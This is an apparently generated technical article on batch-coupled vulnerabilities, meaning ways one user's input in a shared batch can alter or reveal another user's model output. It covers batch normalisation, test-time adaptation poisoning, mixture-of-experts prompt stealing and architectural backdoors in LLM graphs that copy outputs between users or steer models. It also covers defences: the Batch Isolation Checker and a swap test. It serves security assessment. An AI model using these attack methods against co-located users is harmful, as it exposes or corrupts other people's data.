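# Batch-coupled vulnerabilities in machine learning: how one input in a shared batch can change the result for another

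## Batches, and how one input can change another's output

Batch-coupled vulnerabilities are weaknesses in machine learning systems that process inputs from several people together. Most large systems group inputs into batches because modern hardware runs the model much faster that way. If the computation mixes inputs within a batch, one person's input can change the result another person receives, or reveal something about what that person sent. Researchers have demonstrated such effects in image classifiers that adjust themselves during use, in models that many devices train jointly, and in the software that serves large language models.

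A batch is a set of inputs that a system processes together in one step. Each input, or sample, might be an image, a sentence, or a set of medical measurements. The software stacks the samples into one array with a row for each, passes the array through the model, and returns each row of the output to whoever sent the matching input. In federated learning, where many devices train one model without pooling their data, the batch is the set of updates the devices send.

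### Why systems work in batches

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a chip has to fetch the network's parameters, or weights, from memory before it can multiply by them. A layer that turns 8,192 numbers into another 8,192 has 134 megabytes of weights at two bytes each. Google's TPU v5e chip can load 8.2 × 10¹¹ bytes and perform 1.97 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so fetching those weights takes about 164 microseconds. The arithmetic for a single token (a word or part of a word, the unit of text a language model processes) takes 0.7 microseconds. With a batch of one, the chip therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for weights to load.

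Once the chip has loaded the weights, it can reuse them for every token in the batch, so processing 240 tokens takes hardly longer than processing one. Above that number, arithmetic speed becomes the limit. The threshold comes from *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which puts it closer to 300 for graphics processors. It depends only on the number of tokens, so they can come from different customers. A language model writing an answer produces one new token per step for each conversation, so a service that wants to keep its chips busy has a strong reason to process many customers' conversations together.

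Samples can be processed in a batch without mixing. In a matrix multiplication, each row of the output depends only on the corresponding row of the input and on the weights, which all samples share. An operation with this property is row-local. A model built entirely from row-local operations could serve many users in one batch and give each the same answer they would have gotten alone, apart from small rounding effects.

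Batches serve two kinds of step. In prediction, which engineers also call inference, the parameters θ stay fixed and the model maps an input x to an output f(x; θ). A parameter update changes θ itself. In the standard method, stochastic gradient descent, the system measures the error, or loss, ℓ on each of m samples, works out how a small change in θ would alter each loss, and moves θ against the average of these gradients:

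θ ← θ − (α/m) · Σᵢ ∂ℓ(xᵢ, θ)/∂θ

Here α is the learning rate, which scales the step. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) point out in *Batch Normalization* that the average over a batch estimates the gradient over the whole training set, and that the estimate improves as the batch grows. So there is a statistical reason to train in batches as well as the hardware one. Training also mixes samples by design, because every sample in the batch contributes to the new θ, and every later prediction uses that θ. Dividing by m reduces a single sample's contribution, but the formula doesn't limit how large that sample's gradient can be.

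### Cross-sample influence and batch isolation

Suppose a system takes a batch x₁, …, xₙ and returns an output for each sample, and write fᵢ for the output that belongs to sample i. The cross-sample influence of sample j on sample i is

I(j → i) = max d( fᵢ(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ), fᵢ(x₁, …, xⱼ′, …, xₙ) )

where xⱼ′ ranges over the allowed replacements for xⱼ, and d is a distance between outputs. Everything else stays fixed: the other samples, the parameters, the size of the batch, and any random numbers the system draws. A system shows batch coupling if this quantity is above zero for some pair of different samples.

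The measured influence depends on the choice of d and the set of allowed replacements. If d compares a classifier's final labels, a neighbour that moves a probability from 0.9 to 0.7 has no influence, but if d compares the probabilities, the influence is at least 0.2. Comparing labels may be enough for someone worried about wrong labels, but it is too coarse for someone worried about disclosure, since small numerical changes can carry information. The set of allowed replacements matters because an attacker who can submit any array of numbers has more options than one whose image must look ordinary to a human inspector. Since the influence is a maximum over all allowed replacements, a tester who tries some of them and sees no change has only a lower bound.

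Batch isolation holds when no user's sample can influence another user's output, whatever else the batch contains. Security researchers call this property non-interference. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov et al., 2025) states it as the requirement that each user's output depend only on that user's own input, and presents a formal check for it.

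Isolation differs from batch invariance, which means that a sample's numerical result stays the same when the size or arrangement of its batch changes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how this property can fail in SGLang, a program that serves language models. Batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding, so the same prompt submitted twice can get two different answers. The definition of influence above keeps the batch size fixed and changes only a neighbour's content.

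### Batch normalisation, worked for one channel

The best-known operation that mixes samples is batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced to make deep networks train faster. Their image classifier reached the accuracy of the original model in one fourteenth of the training steps, and the layer became a standard part of image networks. It acts on each channel separately. A channel is one feature that the network computes for every image, such as the strength of a certain texture, and its value for a given image is an activation. The layer takes the mean μ and variance σ² of the channel over the batch and rescales each activation x:

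z = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift usually follow. Both treat each sample separately, so the example below omits them, along with ε.

Suppose four people each submit one image, and the channel's activations are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The third belongs to the victim. The mean is 2 and the variance is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, so the victim's 3 becomes (3 − 2)/√0.5 = 1.41. If the fourth person instead submits an image whose activation is 10, the mean rises to 4 and the variance to 12.5, and the victim's 3 becomes (3 − 4)/√12.5 = −0.28. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The victim's value in the next layer's input therefore drops from 1.41 to 0, even though the victim submitted the same image.

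| Fourth activation | Mean | Variance | The victim's 3, normalised | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 12.5 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 100 | 26.5 | 1,801.25 | −0.55 | 0 |

With the other three values fixed, the normalised 3 depends only on the fourth activation t and equals (6 − t)/√(3t² − 12t + 20). It peaks at 1.53, when t is 4/3, and crosses zero at t = 6. If t can be anywhere between 0 and 10, the normalised 3 ranges from −0.28 to 1.53, so the cross-sample influence on it is 1.81. Without any limit on t, the influence is still only about 2.10, because a very large t increases the variance along with the mean and the normalised 3 never falls below −0.58. In a batch of n, one enormous value pushes all the others towards the same number, −1/√(n − 1), so the differences between them shrink towards zero.

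Larger batches weaken the effect without removing it. Suppose the pattern 1, 2, 3, 2 is repeated sixteen times to make a batch of 64, and a single 2 is changed to a 10. The normalized value of each victim's 3 drops from 1.41 to 0.72. Silencing the channel would now take an activation of 66, compared with 6 in the batch of four. A real attacker also has less direct control than in this example, because attackers submit images, which earlier layers turn into activations. Each image produces activations at many positions, and all of them enter the mean and variance. However, a deep network contains many batch-normalization layers, and each one passes its disturbance on to the next.

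### Why stored statistics separate the samples again

Ioffe and Szegedy saw no use for this dependence after training. For prediction, they wrote, "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically". They therefore estimated the mean and variance of each channel over the training data, stored both, and used them for every later input. If the stored mean is 2 and the stored variance is 0.5, an activation of 3 normalises to 1.41 whether its neighbour is 2, 10 or 100. With μ and σ² constant, the layer multiplies by one fixed number and adds another. This operation is row-local, so batch normalisation in this mode does not couple samples at prediction time. This holds only while the system uses the stored numbers and does not update them. A deployment that runs the layer in its training mode brings the coupling back.

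Training cannot simply use stored averages too. Suppose a layer adds a learned bias b and then subtracts the average. If the updates ignore how the average depends on b, each one raises b to reduce the loss, but the subtraction cancels the change, so b keeps growing while the loss stays the same. In Ioffe and Szegedy's first experiments, models diverged when the normalisation was computed outside the gradient step, and *Batch Renormalization* (2017) gives the same reason for not normalising by moving averages during training. Batch normalisation therefore usually couples samples during training but not during prediction.

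### Influence now and influence later

In the worked example, the layer processes the attacker's image and the victim's image in the same step. This is same-batch influence, which ends with the batch. Carried influence affects later batches through stored parameters or statistics.

A system usually collects its stored statistics by moving the stored mean a little towards the batch mean after each training batch, by the rule μ_stored ← λ·μ_stored + (1 − λ)·μ_batch, and updating the variance the same way. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (Wu and Johnson, 2021), a review of the layer's pitfalls, uses λ = 0.9 in one of its experiments. A deployed system might normalise by its stored statistics but keep updating them from users' inputs. With this λ, if it starts with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5 and then receives the batch that contains the 10, the stored mean moves to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4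 = 2.2 and the variance to 1.7. A person in the next batch with an activation of 3 then gets 0.61 instead of 1.41. Even after twenty further batches of ordinary inputs, each with mean 2 and variance 0.5, the same activation yields only 1.21.

The rule gives old batches less and less weight, so this trace fades. A gradient update has no built-in forgetting, so a change to θ persists until later updates happen to undo it. Only same-batch influence requires a co-located attacker, one whose inputs share a batch with the victim's. With carried influence, the attacker's inputs may have been processed long before the victim's arrive. A service that gave every customer a separate batch would stop same-batch influence, but carried influence would remain as long as all the batches updated the same stored values.

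### Wrong results, disclosure and loss of service

Cross-sample influence can do three kinds of harm. The first is a wrong result. The silenced channel is a small example. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives a full-scale one, in which crafted images made image classifiers mislabel untouched images in the same batch.

Disclosure relies on influence in the opposite direction, from the victim's input to the attacker's output. Suppose the attacker now owns the 3 and knows that two of the other activations are 1 and 2. If they can see their own normalised value, −0.283, at full precision, they can solve for the missing activation, which must be 10. Outside this toy case, an attacker sees only the end of a long computation and has to guess candidates for the victim's input. Guessing can be enough. In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and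 colleagues (2026) recovered a neighbour's text from a number scale that both inputs shared, in experiments with two inputs per batch.

Networks can also learn to use this kind of information without an attacker. Wu and Johnson repeated an experiment from *Batch Renormalization* in which every training batch of 32 images held exactly two images from each of 16 classes, so each image had one partner with the same label. The network could use this pattern only through the mean and variance that the batch shared in each channel, and it came to rely on them. It predicted well when test batches kept the pattern, but badly when they contained random images or when the normalization layer used stored statistics.

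When the harm is lost service, the victim's answer may be correct but late. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) analyses language-model services in which requests continuously join and leave a running batch and share a pool of memory. If the service admits requests in order of arrival, then when there is not enough free memory for the request at the head of the queue, every request behind it waits too. The paper assumes that the pool is not partitioned between customers and claims to give sufficient conditions under default settings, so it does not settle whether services with other scheduling rules are vulnerable. The formula for influence captures this harm only if fᵢ includes the time of delivery as well as the content.

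### When coupling is wanted

Much of machine learning depends on samples affecting one another. A model learns because each training example shifts the parameters used for all later inputs. Even the noise that other samples in a batch add during training can help. Wu and Johnson computed batch normalization statistics over groups of 2 to 1,024 images and found the lowest error on new images with groups of 32 to 128, where some of that noise remained.

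Coupling can also make a model more accurate when its inputs differ from its training data. Wu and Johnson took a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on corrupted versions. Without changing the weights, they recomputed the normalisation statistics from 1,000 images with the same type of corruption. The error rate fell from 40.8% to 33.1% for altered contrast, from 64.4% to 52.5% for added Gaussian noise, and from 40.4% to 36.7% for heavy JPEG compression. Engineers build systems that adapt to their inputs because of gains of this size.

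In the same experiment, the model misclassified 23.4% of clean photographs with its original statistics and 39.7% of them with statistics from the contrast-altered images. Its weights were unchanged, so the increase shows how much its accuracy depends on the two numbers stored for each channel. The increase doesn't measure the effect of an attack, because no adversary chose the contrast-altered images.

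Whether coupling is a security problem depends on who owns the samples. Wu and Johnson warn that taking statistics from the current batch at prediction time is "often not a legitimate algorithm", because the model's predictions for each sample are no longer independent. They make an exception for one kind of object detector, which first proposes hundreds of regions within a picture and then classifies them as a batch. One person supplied the whole picture, so coupling its regions does not expose one person's data to another. In a version trained with one image per processor, using batch statistics raised the detection score from 30.7 to 41.5 on a scale of 100.

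A hospital that adapts a classifier to a batch of its own scans is in much the same position, provided it trusts the source of every scan. A public service that combines requests from unrelated customers can use the same layer and arithmetic, but its situation is different because any customer may want to spoil or read another's result, and customers generally can't choose who shares their batch.

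## Who shares a batch, and how much of it an attacker needs

An assessor can judge much of the risk before examining the model by finding out who shares a batch. The first questions are whose inputs the system groups, who controls the grouping and order, and what share of a batch one outsider could supply. The next are what the outsider could know about the model and other people's inputs, what outputs they receive, and whether the system stores anything that an input can change. Published attacks differ widely in their assumptions on these points. Some succeed nearly every time in experiments but depend on a placement of inputs that a deployed system would almost never produce by chance.

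### Whose inputs, and who groups them

Account names do not reliably identify whose inputs are in a batch. In *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) divide each batch into attacker, victim and benign inputs, and note that these roles need not match separate accounts or devices. Even a single hospital's batch can therefore contain an outsider's input.

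In a shared language-model service, the scheduler decides which requests run together. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), which looks for faults by sending serving software many valid requests, describes an ordinary client as controlling the content and settings of its own requests, when it sends them, and when it cancels or disconnects. The client can try to make its requests overlap with other people's, but it can't choose a victim, see the server's internal state or direct the scheduler.

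An input's position in the batch can matter, as well as which other inputs share the batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and some versions limit how many tokens each expert accepts. If the router assigns places in batch order, earlier inputs may fill the expert that the last input's tokens would otherwise go to. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) changed a model's answer this way when the victim's input came last in a batch of eight, but failed when it came first. They controlled the other seven inputs, and they concede that an attacker could not realistically guarantee such a grouping.

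*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) assumes a still stronger attacker, who knows the full model, chooses the positions, and can have the same secret prompt processed repeatedly alongside new guesses. The attack took about 100 queries per token, so an attacker would have far too few chances if a customer sent the prompt only once. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could influence a batch's composition through timing.

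### Continuous batching

Language-model servers commonly use continuous batching, in which a new conversation joins the running batch when there is room and leaves when its answer is complete. According to Foerster and colleagues, two conversations grouped by the server stay together until one of them ends, because regrouping them midway would require reorganising stored intermediate results, which is resource-intensive. If an attacker's conversation happens to be grouped with a target's even once, the two can therefore share hundreds of steps.

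There are exceptions. When memory runs short, version 0.11.2 of the serving program vLLM by default interrupts the most recently admitted request first, as *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* describes. The attacker in that paper avoids per-account limits by spreading requests over several accounts, but limits tied to a payment method or a verified entity still hold.

An attacker's share of the batch depends on how long their requests run as well as how many they send, because requests stay in the batch while they run. If an attacker sends 1% of requests and each runs ten times as long as an ordinary one, the attacker holds on average 0.01 × 10 / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99), or 9.2%, of the occupied places. A single request that runs for a minute on a server that receives two others a second can share steps with about 120 of them.

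Large services run many copies of a model, and two requests can share a batch only if they reach the same copy. With 50 copies and random assignment, one long-running attacker request has a 2% chance of reaching the victim's copy. If the attacker sends 50 such requests, the chance that at least one reaches it is 64%.

How often unrelated customers share a batch in practice is an open question. Foerster and colleagues write that co-location "arises naturally in multi-tenant serving systems", but they give no rate for any live service, and their experiments deliberately put attacker and victim in the same batch. There is less evidence about services that adapt to mixed batches. Nguyen and Nguyen assume a shared service of this kind but name no deployed example. An operator can measure how often customers share a batch in its own system by logging whose requests ran in each step.

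### What the attacker knows and sees

Wu and colleagues assume an attacker, such as a malicious insider, who has the model's current parameters and can read the other samples in the batch. The attacker can use the parameters to calculate how changing each pixel of a malicious image would move the victim's result, and the other samples to do this for the specific batch the system is about to process. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge may be hard to get, since some users keep their images secret.

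Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. An adapting model changes on the provider's machines, so an outsider usually has only its initial weights. The outsider also sees only their own queries. Su and colleagues would count all of these queries, including harmless ones, against the attacker's budget, and would not let the attacker monopolise the stream. Repeated probing, a standard method against fixed models, also works poorly here because each query may change the model.

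Hiding the current weights is still weak protection. Su and colleagues started from the released weights and trained a local copy to match the live model's answers to the attacker's own inputs. Poisoned images made with this copy worked about as well as those made with the live model.

Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker knows even less, since it doesn't know the adaptation method either. The victim's image must carry a pattern the attacker has chosen, which could be a patch on a photographed object, and in the main experiments the attacker supplies half of a batch of 200. Wu and colleagues needed only 10 images in 200 on one benchmark and about 40 on another. The two attacks have different goals, so this difference doesn't measure how much the extra knowledge helps, but it shows why an assessor should always report the attacker's share of the batch with a success rate.

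An attacker who can alter the model before deployment needs very little of the batch. In the attack Küchler and colleagues describe, the attacker edits the model's computation so that a later request with a secret trigger connects its row of the batch to another user's. One such request is enough, even if the server batches correctly and shuffles the order. Any operator that loads model files from outside could face this attack, as could any customer who doesn't trust the hosting provider.

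Federated learning gives both the clients and the server inside access by design. Each round, a client receives the shared model and controls the update it returns. The server chooses the participants and sees their updates unless a protocol hides them. Training data can leak through those updates. Foerster and colleagues cite a 2021 demonstration in which Yin and colleagues recovered individual training images from gradients averaged over a batch.

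The attacker in Foerster and colleagues' language-model experiments is an ordinary user who knows which model is running and sees one number per step, the log probability of the most likely token. Some public interfaces return this number. If the weights are public, the attacker can test guesses about the victim's text on a local copy. Otherwise, the attacker must test them through the service in batches that contain nobody else's inputs, which requires much more control over how inputs are grouped. Noise is another obstacle. Foerster and colleagues accepted a guess when two log probabilities agreed to within a millionth, but when they sent one prompt 20 times to a live service with random sampling nominally off, the log probabilities varied.

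| Attacker | Controls | Knows or sees | Where this can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box with read access (Wu and colleagues) | Some inputs in the batch | Current weights and other users' inputs | An insider at the provider |
| Grey-box (Su and colleagues; Nguyen and Nguyen) | Some inputs in the batch | Originally released weights | A shared service that adapts a public model |
| Malicious client | One or more updates | The shared model each round | Federated learning with open enrolment or poorly secured devices |
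| Malicious server | Choice of clients and the model they receive | Updates, individually unless a protocol hides them | Federated learning whose organiser the clients do not trust |
| Tampered model file (Küchler and colleagues) | The model before deployment, and one request in the batch | What the altered model copies into the attacker's output | An operator that loads outside files, or an untrusted host |
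| Co-located user (Foerster and colleagues) | Their own inputs | Which model is running, and their own log probabilities | A shared service that returns log probabilities and computes a number scale across the batch |

### The placement arithmetic

Suppose each input belongs to the attacker with probability p, independently of the rest. A victim in a batch of n has n − 1 neighbours. The number K of attacker inputs among them follows the binomial distribution, so the chance of at least k is

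P(K ≥ k) = 1 − Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ C(n − 1, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ʲ

where C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j neighbours. With 1% of the traffic and a batch of 200, the chance that the victim has at least one attacker input for company is 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 86%. The chance of ten or more, which is 5% of the batch, is about 4 in 100,000.

At this traffic share, someone who has planted a tampered model could reach most victims, since that attack needs only one neighbour in the batch. An attack that needs ten neighbours would almost never get them by chance, but with 5% of the traffic, the probability of getting ten or more rises to 54%. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the attacker controlled all seven other places in a batch of eight. If inputs are grouped at random, an attacker with 1% of the traffic would fill all seven with a probability of 0.01⁷, or one in a hundred trillion.

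A placement that is rare for one victim may still occur regularly across a service. If a service runs 1,000 batches a day, each with 200 inputs, an attacker who sends 1% of the traffic will have ten or more inputs in about one batch a month. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to spoil anyone's results, but it is little use against a particular person.

The same formula applies to a round of federated learning, with devices in place of requests. If 1% of devices are malicious and the server draws 200 at random, 87% of rounds include at least one malicious device. A malicious server picks the participants itself, so random selection does not protect against it.

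Carried influence needs no shared batch, so this arithmetic does not limit it. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports that ten poisoned samples can be enough to damage a model that keeps adapting. An attacker with 1% of the traffic sends ten inputs in every thousand. Su and colleagues object that this attack sends all its poisoned samples before adaptation begins. The result therefore does not show whether ten inputs scattered through ordinary traffic would do the same harm.

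### Small batches and bursts of traffic

The victim is less likely to share a smaller batch with the attacker, but the attacker needs fewer inputs to make up a given percentage of that batch. The figures below assume that the attacker sends 1% of the traffic and that inputs are grouped at random.

| Batch size | Chance of at least one attacker input beside the victim | Inputs needed for 5% of the batch | Chance of at least that many |
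|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.8% | 1 | 6.8% |
| 20 | 17% | 1 | 17% |
| 40 | 32% | 2 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 5 | 0.33% |
| 200 | 86% | 10 | 0.004% |

Cutting the batch from 200 to 20 reduces exposure to one-neighbour attacks about fivefold, but makes it thousands of times more likely that an attacker will hold a 5% share of the batch. This comparison assumes that 5% is enough for an attack at every batch size. Wu and colleagues got their figures from batches of 200, so anyone relying on smaller batches should test that assumption separately.

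Random grouping is an assumption. Many systems batch whatever arrives together, and an attacker can choose when to send. If the attacker sends the same daily total within one tenth of the day, there are 10 attacker inputs for every 99 others during that period, a share of 9.2%. The chance that a victim's batch of 200 contains ten or more attacker inputs rises from 4 in 100,000 to 99%. The attacker reaches only a tenth of the day's victims, but with the concentration the attack requires.

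*Where the Savings Go* (2026) analyzes a much shorter burst. The paper is about a timing leak from cached prompts, but its traffic model also applies to shared batches. Other users' requests arrive independently, at an average of 2.27 a second. The attacker sends 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds but keeps a low average rate overall. The expected number of other arrivals in that window is 0.17, so the chance of none is e^(−0.17), or 84%.

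That suits the timing attack, which needs a window with no other traffic. An attacker who wants to influence a neighbour would supply almost all of a batch formed only from that window, but about five times in six the batch would contain no victim. Under continuous batching, it would also include requests that were already running. To catch a particular person's request, the attacker would have to know roughly when it will arrive, which is easier if it comes from a job that runs at the same minute every hour.

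An assessor should therefore measure the largest share of a batch that an outsider could supply while the system collects it. A limit on requests per day, or even per minute, does not cap that share.

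## Finding the points where a model mixes samples

Once an assessor knows who shares a batch, they need to find every operation through which one person's input can affect another's result. A sensible order is to sort the model's operations by hand, run a static check that follows each person's data through the computation, and then test the running system by replacing one person's input. Sorting comes first because it shows which conditions the later test has to create.

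### Sorting the operations

Multiplying by weights, adding a bias and applying a ReLU are all row-local, but an average may not be. Suppose four customers' inputs form an array with four rows and three columns, one column for each feature. Averaging along each row gives four numbers, each of which depends on one customer's input. Averaging down each column gives three numbers, each of which depends on all four customers' inputs. In most software both calculations use the same function with a different axis number, so the assessor can't tell from the function's name whether it mixes inputs. The assessor has to check which axis is used and what that axis represents at that point in the model, because models often reshape and transpose their arrays.

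Attention, the operation that lets a language model use other tokens in the text when processing each token, isn't row-local when every token has its own row. But it doesn't mix users if it uses only tokens from the same conversation. Servers that pack several conversations into one long array rely on a mask to keep attention within each conversation, and a mistake in that mask would let one customer's input directly affect another's result.

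The table lists the main operations that do mix rows.

| Operation | How other rows enter | When a neighbour's input makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics, as in batch normalisation | The layer uses a mean and variance taken over the batch | Almost always |
| Batch-wide minimum and maximum, as in dynamic quantisation | The extremes set one number scale for everyone | When the neighbour supplies or removes an extreme value |
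| Routing with limited capacity, in some mixture-of-experts models | Tokens compete for places at an expert | When the expert is full |
| Losses that compare samples | Each sample's loss includes scores against the others | When the system updates its parameters from that loss |
| Averaged gradients | One update combines every sample's gradient | When the system uses the updated parameters |
| Copying between rows | An index selects another person's row | When the index points there |

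Several of these mixing points usually have no effect. An ordinary value from a neighbour does not change a batch-wide maximum, and a router with spare capacity handles each token independently. A test that uses one typical neighbour could therefore miss both.

Losses that compare samples are easy to overlook, because the model's own layers may all be row-local. A common kind trains a model to match each image with its caption and to reject the other captions in the batch. If s(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the model's score for image i with caption j, the loss for image i is

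ℓᵢ = −log( exp s(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(xᵢ, yⱼ) )

Suppose an image in a batch of four scores 2 with its own caption and 0 with the other three. Its loss is 0.34. If someone replaces one of the other captions with text that also scores 2, the loss rises to 0.82, although the image and its caption haven't changed. The gradient and the system's update change too. A system that only predicts never computes this loss, so the assessor needs to know whether the deployed system updates itself.

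Even matrix multiplication is row-local only if the chip computes it in the usual way. Some fast methods save work by adding rows together before multiplying and relying on the unwanted terms to cancel. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that rounding can stop these terms from cancelling completely, which leaves a trace of one request in another's output.

### Mixing that someone has added on purpose

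Küchler and colleagues built models with architectural backdoors, which are hidden changes to a model's operations rather than its weights. One backdoor replaces the victim's output with the attacker's, so the attacker controls the answer the victim receives. Another copies the victim's output to the attacker and leaves the victim's copy intact. Both work every time once the attacker has activated them, because they only move data from one row of the batch to another.

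A less direct backdoor steers the model towards a behaviour the attacker chooses, such as refusing to help. It can also make the model repeat the user's prompt, which the copying attacks cannot recover. In trials with 100 text samples on three small language models, steering each model's best layer made it repeat the prompt in 88% to 100% of answers, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models. Steering the best layer also made all three models refuse every request. Success rates varied greatly between layers, but an attacker with a copy of the model can test each layer beforehand and use the best one.

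An untrusted hosting provider could plant such a change, as could anyone who trains, fine-tunes or distributes the model, or an employee with access to the deployment process. Malicious software in the tools that compile the model could also add it. Küchler and colleagues think the main danger comes from third parties who convert models to other formats or post fine-tuned versions on public sites, since code review may deter an employee of a large laboratory.

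A human reviewer would have little chance of noticing the change. The two copying attacks together add 19 operations to a model with more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Ordinary tests don't reveal the change either, because the altered model behaves normally until a request contains the attacker's trigger.

### Following each person's data through the graph

Küchler and colleagues wrote the Batch Isolation Checker to detect these changes without knowing the trigger. It reads models in ONNX, an open file format that describes a model as a graph of operations and the data passed between them. The checker needs no real inputs. It labels every element of the input array with its owner and works out which labels could reach each element of the output.

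The checker first labels each input element with the number of the user who supplied it and gives the model's weights a neutral label. It then goes through the graph in order and applies a rule for each operation. A ReLU leaves labels as they are. An addition combines the labels of the two numbers it adds, and a matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the numbers that enter each output element. Reshaping an array moves the labels along with the numbers. At the end, every element of user 5's output should carry only the label 5.

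Storing the full set of owners for every element would be expensive, since a batch of 64 users allows 2⁶⁴ different sets and a large model has enormous arrays. The checker stores only the smallest and largest label in each set. That is enough, because a set of labels has exactly one member when its smallest and largest members are equal. Two pairs combine by the rule

(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

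The neutral label is (+∞, −∞), which leaves any pair it meets unchanged. Suppose a model with six users in its batch adds user 2's value to user 5's:

| Step | Label pair on user 5's element |
|---|---|
| User 5's value enters | (5, 5) |
| The model multiplies it by a weight | (5, 5) |
| The model adds user 2's value, labelled (2, 2) | (2, 5) |
| The model applies a ReLU | (2, 5) |
| The model adds user 3's value, labelled (3, 3) | (2, 5) |

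The checker flags the output because the two numbers in the final pair differ. The pair no longer shows that user 3 took part, but this doesn't affect the result because the checker only compares the two numbers. Combining pairs never raises the first number or lowers the second, so no later addition or multiplication can turn (2, 5) back into (5, 5).

The checker passes a pair only if its two numbers are equal and match the expected owner. Checking only for equality would miss a case where the model replaced user 5's output with a copy of user 2's, because the pair would be (2, 2).

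Data can also affect a result without entering it. If user 2's value decides which of two numbers the model writes into user 5's row, the result carries information about user 2 even if both numbers belong to user 5. The checker follows these dependencies too. For operations that select rows by an index, the rule can follow the exact row if the index is a fixed constant, but it has to assume that a randomly drawn index could select any row. The checker therefore attaches an extra mark to random values.

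These rules can flag operations that keep users apart, because a label means only that a user's data might have influenced a number. If a model adds user 2's value to user 5's and later subtracts it exactly, the result doesn't depend on user 2, but the pair remains (2, 5). Xie and colleagues designed matrix multiplications that mix rows as whole numbers and then cancel the mixture exactly. A graph that spelled out those steps would fail the check even though it keeps users apart, so a flag is a reason to inspect the operation.

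### The survey of 1,680 model files

Küchler and colleagues tested the checker on real models from the ONNX Community, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They took all 519 repositories with permissive licences and kept the versions with 8-bit integers and 16-bit numbers, which gave 1,680 files totalling about a terabyte.

The checker proved 361 of the files (21%) isolated and found leaks in 269 (16%). All the leaks came from one operation used in dynamic quantisation, which sets its number scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole array, including other users' rows. Nobody appears to have introduced the leaks maliciously, and Küchler and colleagues think they may be difficult to exploit.

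The remaining 1,050 files, or 63%, received neither verdict because each failed at least one requirement for checking. A file had to be valid ONNX, and the size of every array in its graph had to follow from the input sizes the researchers had fixed. The researchers also had to establish whether the model used batches and, if so, which axis held the different users. Finally, the checker needed a rule for every operation in the graph. The lack of a verdict therefore doesn't show whether a model leaks.

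Some of these obstacles come from analyzing many models. Model files often leave the batch size and text length open until someone runs them, so the researchers had to choose values based on the input names and check unusual cases by hand. An engineer who is about to deploy one model knows its sizes and its batch axis. Missing rules and models whose array sizes depend on the data would still be problems.

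Of the 630 files with a verdict, 43% leaked. That figure doesn't estimate how common leaks are among deployed models, because the survey kept 8-bit versions by design and every leak it found came from a form of 8-bit quantisation. The figure also excludes models the checker could not handle.

The check is fast enough to run on every release. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a machine with 32 virtual processors, and an operator needs to check each version only once.

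### The limits of a static proof

Each of the 361 proofs applies to a single set of input sizes. Someone could build a backdoor that is inactive in a batch of 16 but works in a batch of 32, and a check at size 16 would miss it. Küchler and colleagues therefore advise operators to check every variant they deploy. A service that accepts many batch sizes and text lengths might have to run many checks or pad inputs to a few standard sizes.

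The proof also covers only the graph. It assumes that the server assembles each batch correctly and returns each row to the right person, and that the compiler turns the graph into a program without altering it. It also assumes that a language-model server, which stores intermediate results for each conversation between steps, doesn't confuse one customer's stored results with another's. It doesn't cover leaks through timing.

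The checker's rules describe what each operation is supposed to compute, which can differ from what the chip does. For example, an ONNX graph may represent a matrix multiplication as a single node. The rule for that node keeps each user's row separate, as ordinary multiplication does. If the deployed software instead uses one of the fast multiplication methods that add rows together, the graph still passes the check, but the running system may leak. To detect this, the assessor has to run the system.

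### The swap test

A swap test replaces one neighbour's content and checks whether the target's output changes. The procedure below follows the design that Xie and colleagues used for language models, with additions for systems that store information between batches.

1. Choose a target input and at least one neighbour. Keep the hardware, software, batch size, positions, input lengths and random seed the same in every run. If inputs can change anything the system stores, reload the original model before each run.
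2. Record the target's output in as much detail as the system allows, such as every log probability a language model produces.
3. Run the identical batch several more times. Any change in the target's output is noise, and its size sets the threshold for the rest of the test.
4. Replace only the neighbour's content, using other content of the same size, and run the batch again. A change beyond the noise is evidence of coupling.
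5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on a control system whose operations are all row-local. If the target's output changes there as well, the test setup has a fault.
6. Try other targets, neighbours, positions and batch sizes. Include extreme inputs, and replace several neighbours at once.

The replacement has to be the same size because a longer text can change the shape of the arrays, which can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting change in rounding would look like coupling.

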